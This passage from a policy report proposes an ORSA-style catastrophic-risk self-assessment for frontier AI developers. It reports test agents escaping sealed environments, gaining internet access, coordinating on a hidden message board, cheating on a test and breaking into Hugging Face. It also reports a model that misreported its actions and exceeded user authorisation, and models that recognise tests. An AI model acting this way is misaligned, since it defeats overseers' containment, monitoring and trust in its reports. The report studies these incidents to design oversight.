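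Published safety reports would also help courts work out which precautions were reasonable. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts can find a company negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, although most tugboats had none. Published reports could also help careful developers defend themselves, which is why Kierans and colleagues think good documentation would benefit companies too.

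The American ORSA rules keep an insurer's assessment out of private lawsuits. If the same rules applied to AI developers and someone used a model to attack a hospital, the victims could not use the developer's own assessment to sue it, even though that assessment might be the best evidence that the developer knew about the danger.

### Two reports for one developer

A developer could write a full report for the supervisor and a public one without the dangerous details. In the earlier example, a developer expected 20 of 20,000 dangerous requests to get past its filter, but 60 did. It could publish both numbers, the type of harm and the date by which it would fix the problem. The supervisor would also get the requests themselves, the trick users discovered and the test results for the new filter.

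The insurance rules suggest some ways to limit what a developer redacts from the public report. A law could list facts that a developer may never redact, such as missed safety goals, breaches of its own limits and the existence of models it uses only internally. The developer would need the supervisor's permission to redact anything else. Someone who had read both the full and public versions, such as an auditor, could confirm that the public one wasn't misleading.

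The arrangement still depends on a supervisor that can understand the confidential part. If the error in the example were in a redacted section, the 20 specialists could not find it. A supervisor without the expertise would probably miss it too, but the public might assume that the supervisor had checked. A developer could then move its weakest arguments into the confidential report, where nobody would question them. If the supervisor lacks the expertise, a single public report with narrow redactions would probably be safer.

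A supervisor can let outside experts read a confidential report. Article 64's duty of secrecy covers outside experts who work for the supervisor, so an AI supervisor could ask biologists or security researchers to review the sections in their field under the same duty. This would help with the shortage of expertise, provided the reviewers didn't also depend on the developers for work.

The supervisor would also need to tell the public what it had found, and Article 64 is a poor model for this. A supervisor of hundreds of insurers can describe common faults without identifying any of them. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so even an anonymous warning about an unreleased model's hacking ability might reveal which company built it. An AI supervisor would therefore need the power to name developers, at least to state whether it had reviewed the full report and whether the public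 version was accurate.

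## Can a self-assessment work without a capital requirement?

An insurer's ORSA is not the only protection for policyholders, because the insurer must also have enough own funds to cover its SCR. Capital is useful to the insurer and its supervisor in four ways. It gives the board a common unit for comparing risks as different as a storm and a fall in the stock market. It pays claims when losses are larger than expected. It belongs to the shareholders, so they lose money before the policyholders do. Finally, the supervisor knows to act when the insurer's own funds fall below the SCR.

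Frontier AI developers have no capital requirement. Whether a self-assessment could still work for them depends largely on whether something else can do what the capital requirement does for insurers.

### A common unit for unlike risks

An insurer that loses €40 million in a storm and €12 million on its bonds has lost €52 million. An AI developer has no obvious way to add the risk that its model helps someone shut down a power grid to the risk that it helps someone start an epidemic. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend to assess each risk separately in their safety frameworks, and often don't explain how to combine them. It isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer may express a risk as a word such as "moderate", a position in a probability and severity table, or a range of numbers, so two developers'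 reports may be impossible to compare.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest starting with a **risk threshold**, the highest probability of a given harm that a company or regulator will accept. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. A **capability threshold** instead describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards.

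Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and rely on the capability thresholds to make decisions about particular models. They prefer this because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how much harm it will cause. But developers have mostly not set risk thresholds. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five developers' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards.

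### What the risk models estimate

Researchers use quantitative risk models to try to connect an AI model's test scores with real-world harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps. Researchers choose scenarios, break each into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose test scores that indicate how much AI might help, estimate how each part would change with those scores, and combine the results. The aim is a statement such as "a 5% chance of more than $10 billion in damage a year".

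For deliberate misuse, the calculation multiplies the number of attempts a year ($N$), the probability that each succeeds ($P$) and the harm from each success ($h$):

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times P \times h$$

Suppose criminals make 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on small companies, 5% succeed, and each success costs €2 million. The expected harm is €100 million a year. If AI increases the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm is €240 million, so AI has added €140 million.

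Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied this method to cybercrime worldwide in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimated that public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The result is proportional to that starting figure, so this uncertainty alone would put it anywhere between about $14 billion and $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues also chose many of the other inputs themselves and left out the help that AI gives to defenders.

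Their only strong claim is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. They take this threshold from California's SB 53, although the law applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. Every estimate in their range is well above $1 billion. A very rough estimate can therefore be good enough when the result is far from the threshold.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, it compares estimates from nine human experts with those from a language model playing the part of experts. The humans' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the language model's. One human gave a figure that was a third of the risk without AI, apparently overlooking the starting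 figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%.

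The two results concern different events and different AI abilities, though they look similar. Both describe AI in general, so a supervisor couldn't use them to work out how much of the risk comes from any one developer. Anterola and colleagues considered the evidence too thin to calculate a biological limit. Most existing tests measure whether a model can provide knowledge, and there are no agreed tests of how much it helps someone turn a pathogen into a weapon and spread it.

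The bioterrorism estimate is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion at roughly $8 million per death. With a dollar value on deaths, a developer could add the expected losses from epidemics to those from cyberattacks. The 12,000 is an average, based on an extra epidemic about once every 118 years that kills about 1.4 million people. A society might reasonably fear such an epidemic more than the same number of deaths spread evenly over time.

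### When the range is wider than the answer

Suppose a regulator decides that no developer may have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. A developer estimates its own chance at somewhere between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 500. That range runs from one hundredth of the limit to 20 times the limit, so the regulator can't tell whether the developer has met it.

Asking for a single number wouldn't solve the problem. If half the developer's experts believe the lower figure and half believe the upper one, the ordinary average is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for figures that differ by large multiples, is about 1 in 22,000. That is well within the limit, so the developer would have an obvious reason to prefer it. Waiting for evidence wouldn't help much either, since ten years without a catastrophe would be likely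 at either end of the range.

The regulator could instead require the upper end of the range to be below the limit. This developer would then have to reduce its upper estimate to a twentieth of its current value, by adding safeguards or finding better evidence. The EU Code similarly requires a safety margin for uncertainty, although Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out. Such a rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, but it also rewards a company for overstating how much it knows.

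Insurers don't know their exact one-in-200-year loss either. Solvency II partly addresses this by setting a standard formula in law, so an insurer and its supervisor can agree that the Solvency Capital Requirement is €100 million even if both doubt that this figure measures the risk perfectly. An AI regulator could also set a measurable limit by convention, but it would have much less evidence for where to set it.

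### Who pays for the damage?

An insurer's own funds help its customers rebuild after a storm. Liability law could similarly make an AI developer pay its victims, but only up to what the company is worth. In the earlier example, a company worth €5 billion caused €50 billion of damage.

The same limit weakens the owners' reason to prevent the damage. Suppose the developer could spend €20 million a year to reduce the annual chance of this catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected damage would fall by €25 million a year, so society would gain from the spending. But the owners can't lose more than €5 billion, so their expected loss would fall by only €2.5 million a year, and they would be better off not spending the money.

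Victims would also have to win in court, and they might struggle to prove that an attacker would have failed without the model. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' own security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should have a similar responsibility. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

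Mandatory insurance could fix the owners' incentives if an insurer covered the full €50 billion and priced the cover according to the risk. The safeguard would then reduce the developer's premium by about €25 million, more than it cost. However, AI Frontiers explains that insurers have no stable loss record from which to calculate such a premium, and that one catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer's capital. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Its Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The Act helps victims get some money quickly, but Kierans and colleagues note that it doesn't limit the harm.

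The catastrophe bonds described earlier would draw the money from a fund that investors pay into. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund each year and estimates that investors would want annual payments of 10–14% for taking such an uncertain risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which might eventually grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

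Defining the disaster that triggers the bonds would be difficult. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would be faster, but the event might not be a catastrophe. The bonds could also pay out when the whole industry's losses passed a certain total. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless one's mistake.

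None of these arrangements can make up for mass death. If 100,000 people died, a fund of $500 million would pay $5,000 per death. Even a far larger fund could compensate only the families. Life insurance has the same limitation, but a life insurer doesn't cause its customers' deaths, whereas an AI developer could cause the deaths its fund pays for.

The worst catastrophes would also have the least effect on a bond's price, because investors have little reason to charge more for a disaster that would leave nobody able to collect or enforce payment. AI Frontiers argues that the bonds would still make extinction less likely, because developers with better safety practices would pay less. This is possible, but only if the practices that earn the discount also prevent the worst disasters.

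### A line that triggers action

An insurer that falls below its SCR has to show the supervisor how it will recover, even if its competitors are also short of capital. AI developers have tried to set similar limits for themselves, usually with capability thresholds.

Anthropic's original policy was the clearest attempt. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new policy replaced an automatic stop with more flexible responses, and that an executive saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

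This is a serious argument, but it supports giving everyone the same threshold, as Solvency II does, rather than having no threshold. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, so a company can stop without having promised to. But outsiders now have less idea in advance of what would make it stop or when it would start again.

An AI regulator could use a test to set one threshold for all developers. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete every step of a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. No model released before 2026 had done this. In ten attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Claude Mythos Preview six times. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" risk and introduced safeguards under its framework. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so it required no response to Mythos Preview's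 higher score, although the company could still take precautions.

Even this line needs careful definition. Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%, so the regulator would have to fix the number of attempts beforehand. It would also have to fix how much computing the model could use, because a model that fails with a little may succeed with more. Outsiders could already run much of the test, but Anterola and colleagues point out that no authority can yet enforce a common limit. SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

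*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a regulator might set the limit. Developers would model their risks, and independent experts would audit the models. Before allowing a release, the regulator would compare the results with a limit it had already set. This would take the choice of limit away from the company, but the regulator would still face ranges like the one from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 500. For now, a threshold based on a test would be easier to apply.

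A developer also has to be able to afford a pause. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause, but had removed this promise by March 2025. None of the other four frameworks they reviewed mentioned managing finances for this purpose.

Suppose a developer spends €400 million a month and earns €250 million from its existing models. A six-month pause on new models would cost it €900 million, even if its customers stayed. If it has only €300 million in cash, the money will run out after two months, and its board will be under great pressure to decide that the danger has passed. A regulator could require it to hold the full €900 million. This would be a kind of capital requirement, and the regulator could calculate it without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. The money wouldn't compensate victims, but it would give the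 company and its regulator time to act, as an insurer's own funds do.

### A safe company with a dangerous model

An AI developer could remain solvent while endangering other people. Suppose it plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and change it. Its lawyers think courts are unlikely to hold it responsible for what strangers do, and its sales staff expect the release to attract customers. If the developer assessed only the risks to itself, it might approve the plan, even though criminals could remove the model's safeguards and the developer couldn't take the model back.

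Conversely, a chatbot that insults customers might ruin a small developer without causing a catastrophe. A company that ranked its risks by the threat to its own survival could put the chatbot above the published weights.

Different fields use the word "risk" for these different things. Touzet and colleagues distinguish standards for managing risks to an organisation from safety standards, which deal with harm to people. Koessler and colleagues deliberately leave financial, legal and reputational risks to the company out of their thresholds. An assessment of catastrophic risk would also have to leave these out and cover what could happen to outsiders, even if the company never had to pay for it.

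Financial regulation already covers risks to others to some extent. EU pension funds must assess the risks to their members' pensions, and from 2027 a supervisor will be able to ask an insurer how its activities might endanger the wider financial system. In both cases, the risks are mainly financial losses, which are much easier to estimate than deaths from an attack that has never happened.

### Does the assessment need the SCR?

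One could argue that an ORSA works only because insurers must also meet the SCR. If an AI developer's board ignored its assessment, the public might have no other protection. Many insurers wrote weak assessments even though their supervisors could check the results against the capital rules, so there is little reason to expect better from companies without such rules.

An AI regulator would also lack the separation between the ORSA and the SCR that makes it easier for insurers to report risks honestly. With only a self-assessment, the regulator would have to choose whether to attach consequences to a bad result. Without them, the developer could ignore the result, but if a bad result stopped a release, the developer would have a strong reason to avoid finding one. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates, and Collman and colleagues think competition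 already pushes developers to play down their risks.

The main reply is that an ORSA covers both capital and the "other means" that insurers use against risks they can't quantify. An AI developer could likewise list the ways its model might cause a catastrophe, name the safeguard against each, and test what would happen if that safeguard failed. The developer could discover, for example, that two safeguards depended on the same filter, even without knowing whether the overall risk was 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 500.

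Estimating the risk can also be useful when the estimate is unreliable. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed numbers helps experts find exactly where they disagree. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1 in 1,000,000 because she thinks hardly anyone could produce a virus with a model's help, and another puts it at 1 in 500 because he thinks many people could. The developer then knows to test how many people could produce a virus with the model's help.

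An experiment of this kind has already changed some forecasts. In 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results. Their estimates moved noticeably closer together once they had also seen one another's forecasts. Newer models may help more than those in the trial, so the forecasters could need another experiment to know whether they were right to lower their estimates.

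This reply is convincing about what an assessment can discover, but less convincing about what a company will do in response. An insurer assesses unquantified risks in addition to those covered by the SCR, whereas such risks would make up most of an AI developer's assessment. The developer's board might decide that a serious but unmeasured danger could wait until after the next release.

A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping the assessment separate from the rule that stops a release. For example, the 32-step hacking test could trigger compulsory safeguards whatever the developer concluded in its own assessment. The developer could then report that the test missed a danger without automatically blocking its product, much as an insurer can report that the standard formula underestimates its flood risk. The regulator would still need the power to act on the report, because the test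 might have missed the most important danger.

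## What would a catastrophic-risk self-assessment for an AI developer look like?

The design below is original to this report. It borrows the main parts of the ORSA: a company-wide view, tests of what could go wrong, a board accountable for the results, and a supervisor that reads them. But it would assess harm to other people instead of the developer's solvency. The threshold for stopping a release would remain a separate rule.

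### What it would cover

The assessment would cover every model the developer has, including those still in training and those it never plans to sell, and every place those models run, whether in products, in employees' daily work, on contractors' platforms or in the company's own tests. It would also cover the training the company plans for the next year.

Tests of dangerous abilities belong on this list because testers ask a model to do something harmful, often with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 makes no firm commitment on this point, since it says the company's risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

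Smaller developers would object to the cost. Some costs grow with the business, such as OpenAI's expanded monitoring, which the company estimates adds about 20% to the computing it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But a team of specialists that costs €2 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue at a developer that earns €10 billion, and 10% at one that earns €20 million.

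Exempting developers based on size alone would be dangerous, since a small company can have a very capable model. It would be better to base the exemption on how capable a developer's models are. A developer whose models are far weaker than those already on the market could send the supervisor a few pages explaining why it should be exempt, much as an insurer with no material exposure to climate change would explain why it has none.

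### The steps

The developer would carry out six steps:

1. List every model, everyone who can use it, and the safeguards that are on in each place.
2. Describe how each model could contribute to a catastrophe, and name the safeguards against it.
3. Test what would happen if those safeguards failed, separately and together.
4. Start from a catastrophe and work backwards to its causes.
5. Repeat the exercise for the models it plans to train.
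6. Decide what to change, by what date, and who is responsible.

Developers can do much of this assessment before a new model exists. Campos and colleagues suggest that they model the risks, set the thresholds and predict the necessary safeguards before training, so that afterwards they only have to measure the model's abilities and look for unexpected risks.

The third step could start with a calculation. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests a month on its agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). An agent tries to leave its sealed environment in one test in 1,000, or 100 times a month. The environment blocks 99% of these attempts, so one agent a month gets out. A monitoring system detects 95% of these escapes, so one goes undetected about every 20 months.

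| Situation | Agents that get out each month | Agents that escape unnoticed each month |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards work as expected | 1 | 0.05 |
| Nobody has turned on the monitoring | 1 | 1 |
| One agent shows the others the way out | 100 | 5 |
| Both problems happen together | 100 | 100 |

The first row assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If agents can share what they learn, a single flaw in the containment lets all of them escape. The developer can see that it should prevent agents from communicating even without a precise figure for the number of attempts.

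The fourth step is a reverse stress test, in which the developer asks what would have to happen for its models to cause a catastrophe. Campos and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers already use "fault trees", which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could produce it. To cause a catastrophe without a human accomplice, an agent would need at least four things: the skill to do serious damage, a motive to do something its developer didn't want, a way to reach outside systems, and enough time before anyone stopped it. If the developer can't rule out the skill or the motive, safety depends on sealing the agent off from outside systems and monitoring it closely enough to stop it in time.

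All these estimates depend on tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific test settings. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which such recognition would block further work.

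A model can also behave worse in a test than in normal use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack the systems around it could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public product's instructions and software. A developer that measured only the public version would therefore badly underestimate the risk in its own laboratory. The developer should report the test conditions for every figure in the assessment.

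### The board, the report and the supervisor

The board would set limits before it saw the results. Suppose it will accept no more than one unnoticed escape in ten years. The estimated rate of one every 20 months is six times that limit. To meet it, the developer would have to notice about 99.2% of escapes instead of 95%, strengthen the seal, or run fewer tests.

The directors would have to challenge the assessment and then approve it. The minutes would record their questions and any resulting changes, and the head of risk could add a written dissent. OpenAI's current arrangement is looser. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company carries out a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" take part in the decision.

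The report would contain the results of all six steps, the assumptions behind them, the range of uncertainty, any dissent, and a comparison of the previous report's forecasts with what happened. This comparison would make it harder for the report to become routine, because a developer that had predicted one escape a month and had six couldn't just copy last year's text.

The full report would go to a public supervisor, and a version without dangerous details would go to the public. The supervisor would have the power to:

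- demand records, question employees and inspect tests;
- require the developer to repeat the assessment with a harsher scenario;
- require a particular weakness to disappear by a deadline;
- suspend an activity that the developer can't show to be under control;
- state publicly that a developer hasn't complied.

The supervisor would also have to answer every report in writing. It wouldn't choose the developer's methods or approve each model, because that would give the board an excuse to leave the risk assessment to the supervisor.

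The company would still be grading itself, and it might be lenient, as many insurers seem to be when they report mild stress tests. The supervisor could make leniency harder by adding one scenario of its own each year. It could also pick 50 tests at random and ask for proof that the monitoring was on. OpenAI has recommended that developers store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can edit, which would make such checks more reliable.

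### When to repeat it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents. By 11 July, 60 days later, the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's computers.

If a problem like this started on a random day, the chance of an assessment falling within the 60 days would be 16% with annual assessments, 33% with one every six months, and 66% with one every three months. New models also arrive quickly. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already tested and rejected a successor.

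A yearly assessment would still be useful, because the board could consider it just before approving the next year's training. But most of the protection would have to come from rules that require an earlier assessment when certain conditions are met.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| A training plan goes beyond the last assessment | The next run would use twice the computing power of any run the assessment covered |
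| A model gains a dangerous ability | It passes a test that earlier models failed, or the company can no longer rule out that it would |
| A model gains new access | The company gives it internet access, new tools, more working time or a new group of users |
| A safeguard fails | Agents get out of a sealed environment in an unexpected way, or more often than predicted |
| A test stops being informative | Models score close to 100%, or often recognise the test |
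| Responsibility for risk changes | The company splits up its risk team |
| Another developer has a serious incident | A competitor's agents break into an outside company |

The developer would reassess planned changes before making them. After an unplanned event, it would inform its head of risk the same day and the supervisor within three days, then reassess the affected risks within 30 days. In the meantime, the activity could continue only with the head of risk's written consent. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

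OpenAI has voluntarily followed a similar sequence. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees' use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

A trigger based on ability needs a measure of ability. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers share capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing one. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.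 The difficulty of comparing laboratories matters less for a trigger than for a shared limit, because a trigger only has to compare a developer's new model with its old ones.

Triggers also mustn't go off constantly. Zvi Mowshowitz would count any attempt at misconduct as an incident, even if a safeguard prevented it (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Counting attempts is sensible, but the developer in the example has 100 attempts a month and couldn't repeat its assessment for each. It could instead decide in advance how many escapes in a month would trigger a new assessment. If it expects one a month, four or more would happen by chance in only about 2% of months, so four would be a reasonable trigger.

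### What happened at OpenAI

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Many of the agents hadn't been given access to the internet or to one another, but they found ways to get both through an internal software service. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. On-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later, the agents' activity made the service crash. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the company resumed its cyber tests. The agents were communicating again within days.

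The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly because they were trying to cheat on a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for successful attempts at a task.) It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 20 September, another agent in training got limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Late that month, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model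 had been less honest about its actions than its predecessor and had gone beyond what users had authorised.

### What an assessment in spring could have found

If OpenAI had carried out this assessment in April, the list of models and safeguards would probably have shown a gap. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its employees' coding work, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. Its Preparedness Framework also required safeguards during development only for models at the highest level, "Critical".

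The reverse stress test could have drawn on outside evidence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)). Two of the four conditions for a catastrophe were therefore at least plausible on a small scale, so the directors would have had good reason to ask about the other two.

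The safeguard trigger would have fired in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. The alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, would have been another chance for it to fire.

However, a trigger works only if the news reaches someone who can act on it. The leaders who dealt with the crash in July didn't know about the message board the other team had seen in May. Under this design, any employee who saw an agent get out would have to tell the head of risk, who would have both reports. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

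After the May warning, a supervisor could have asked:

- Which models run without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and why?
- What do agents do when they can't solve a task? (OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these.)
- Could an agent that finds a way out tell the others?
- Who can stop a test in the middle of the night, and what would make them do it?

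A supervisor could also have chosen which events to investigate afterwards. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report covers the warnings in May and June, but the outside investigators had no mandate to check that part. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the outside investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

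The assessment might have improved the training pauses too. The board could have decided in advance what evidence it would need to restart training, and the supervisor could have asked outsiders to look for other routes to the internet. They might have found the gap that an agent used in September. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the assessment would probably have added little, because the company found the problem in ordinary testing before release.

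This design benefits from hindsight, since a trigger for late May is easy to write once everyone knows what happened in July. In April, agents forming a group across separate tests would have been one worry among many, and even a specialist might have given it little attention. One of the outside investigators titled a personal account of the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence).

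OpenAI's own account has a similar weakness. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the system available in July might have done worse.

Hindsight also doesn't show how many similar warnings would have come to nothing. Suppose a company receives 50 such warnings a year. If each reassessment takes two people a week, the work requires about two full-time employees. If each reassessment also pauses testing for three days, the company could lose up to 150 days of testing a year. The pauses may be a much greater burden than the staff time, so a company will be tempted to treat warnings as insignificant.

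### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic started with METR in October (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

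They can see most information, but not users' data, legal matters or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, although Anthropic can require it to redact information in categories agreed in advance (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge.

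These evaluators would fit well with a self-assessment because they could check its claims on site, such as whether the monitoring was on in every test. They could also help a supervisor that lacks experts. Six evaluators at each of a dozen developers would make 72 specialists, more than a new public authority could easily hire.

Outside evaluators would be a poor substitute for the supervisor. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it evaluates, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because better staffing wouldn't make METR's authority independent of Anthropic.

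Another conflict is financial. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two also run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. The supervisor could avoid the conflict by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

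Employees also need to know what they can tell an evaluator. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now tell evaluators less. A law could protect anyone who gives information to an evaluator working for the supervisor.

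### Safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

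Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe, whereas an insurer with a bad ORSA can keep operating as long as it meets its legal requirements. OpenAI also wants several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to have a veto over each training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

Developers may not be able to meet this burden with present methods. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the developer has to show that its system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people, which no existing test could establish. Critics in other industries also say that safety cases create false assurance. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. OpenAI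 calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

A safety case supports one decision about one system. The self-assessment would cover risks that involve several systems, such as two models that depend on the same filter. It would also cover the developer's plans for the next year. The developer could use its safety cases as evidence in the self-assessment, and use the results to decide which activities need a safety case.

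OpenAI's proposal also needs a wider scope. Its September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that a safety case should cover a system from development until after deployment. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that it reviews safety before each stage, so its practice may already go beyond the guidelines.

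The Hugging Face incident shows why the scope of safety cases matters. A safety case for the training runs in May would almost certainly have claimed that the agents couldn't reach the internet. The team that saw them do so would have had evidence against a specific claim, and the company would have had to fix the problem or stop the run. But the break-in happened during tests of the models' abilities. If the company had written safety cases only for training, it wouldn't have had to argue that those tests were safe.
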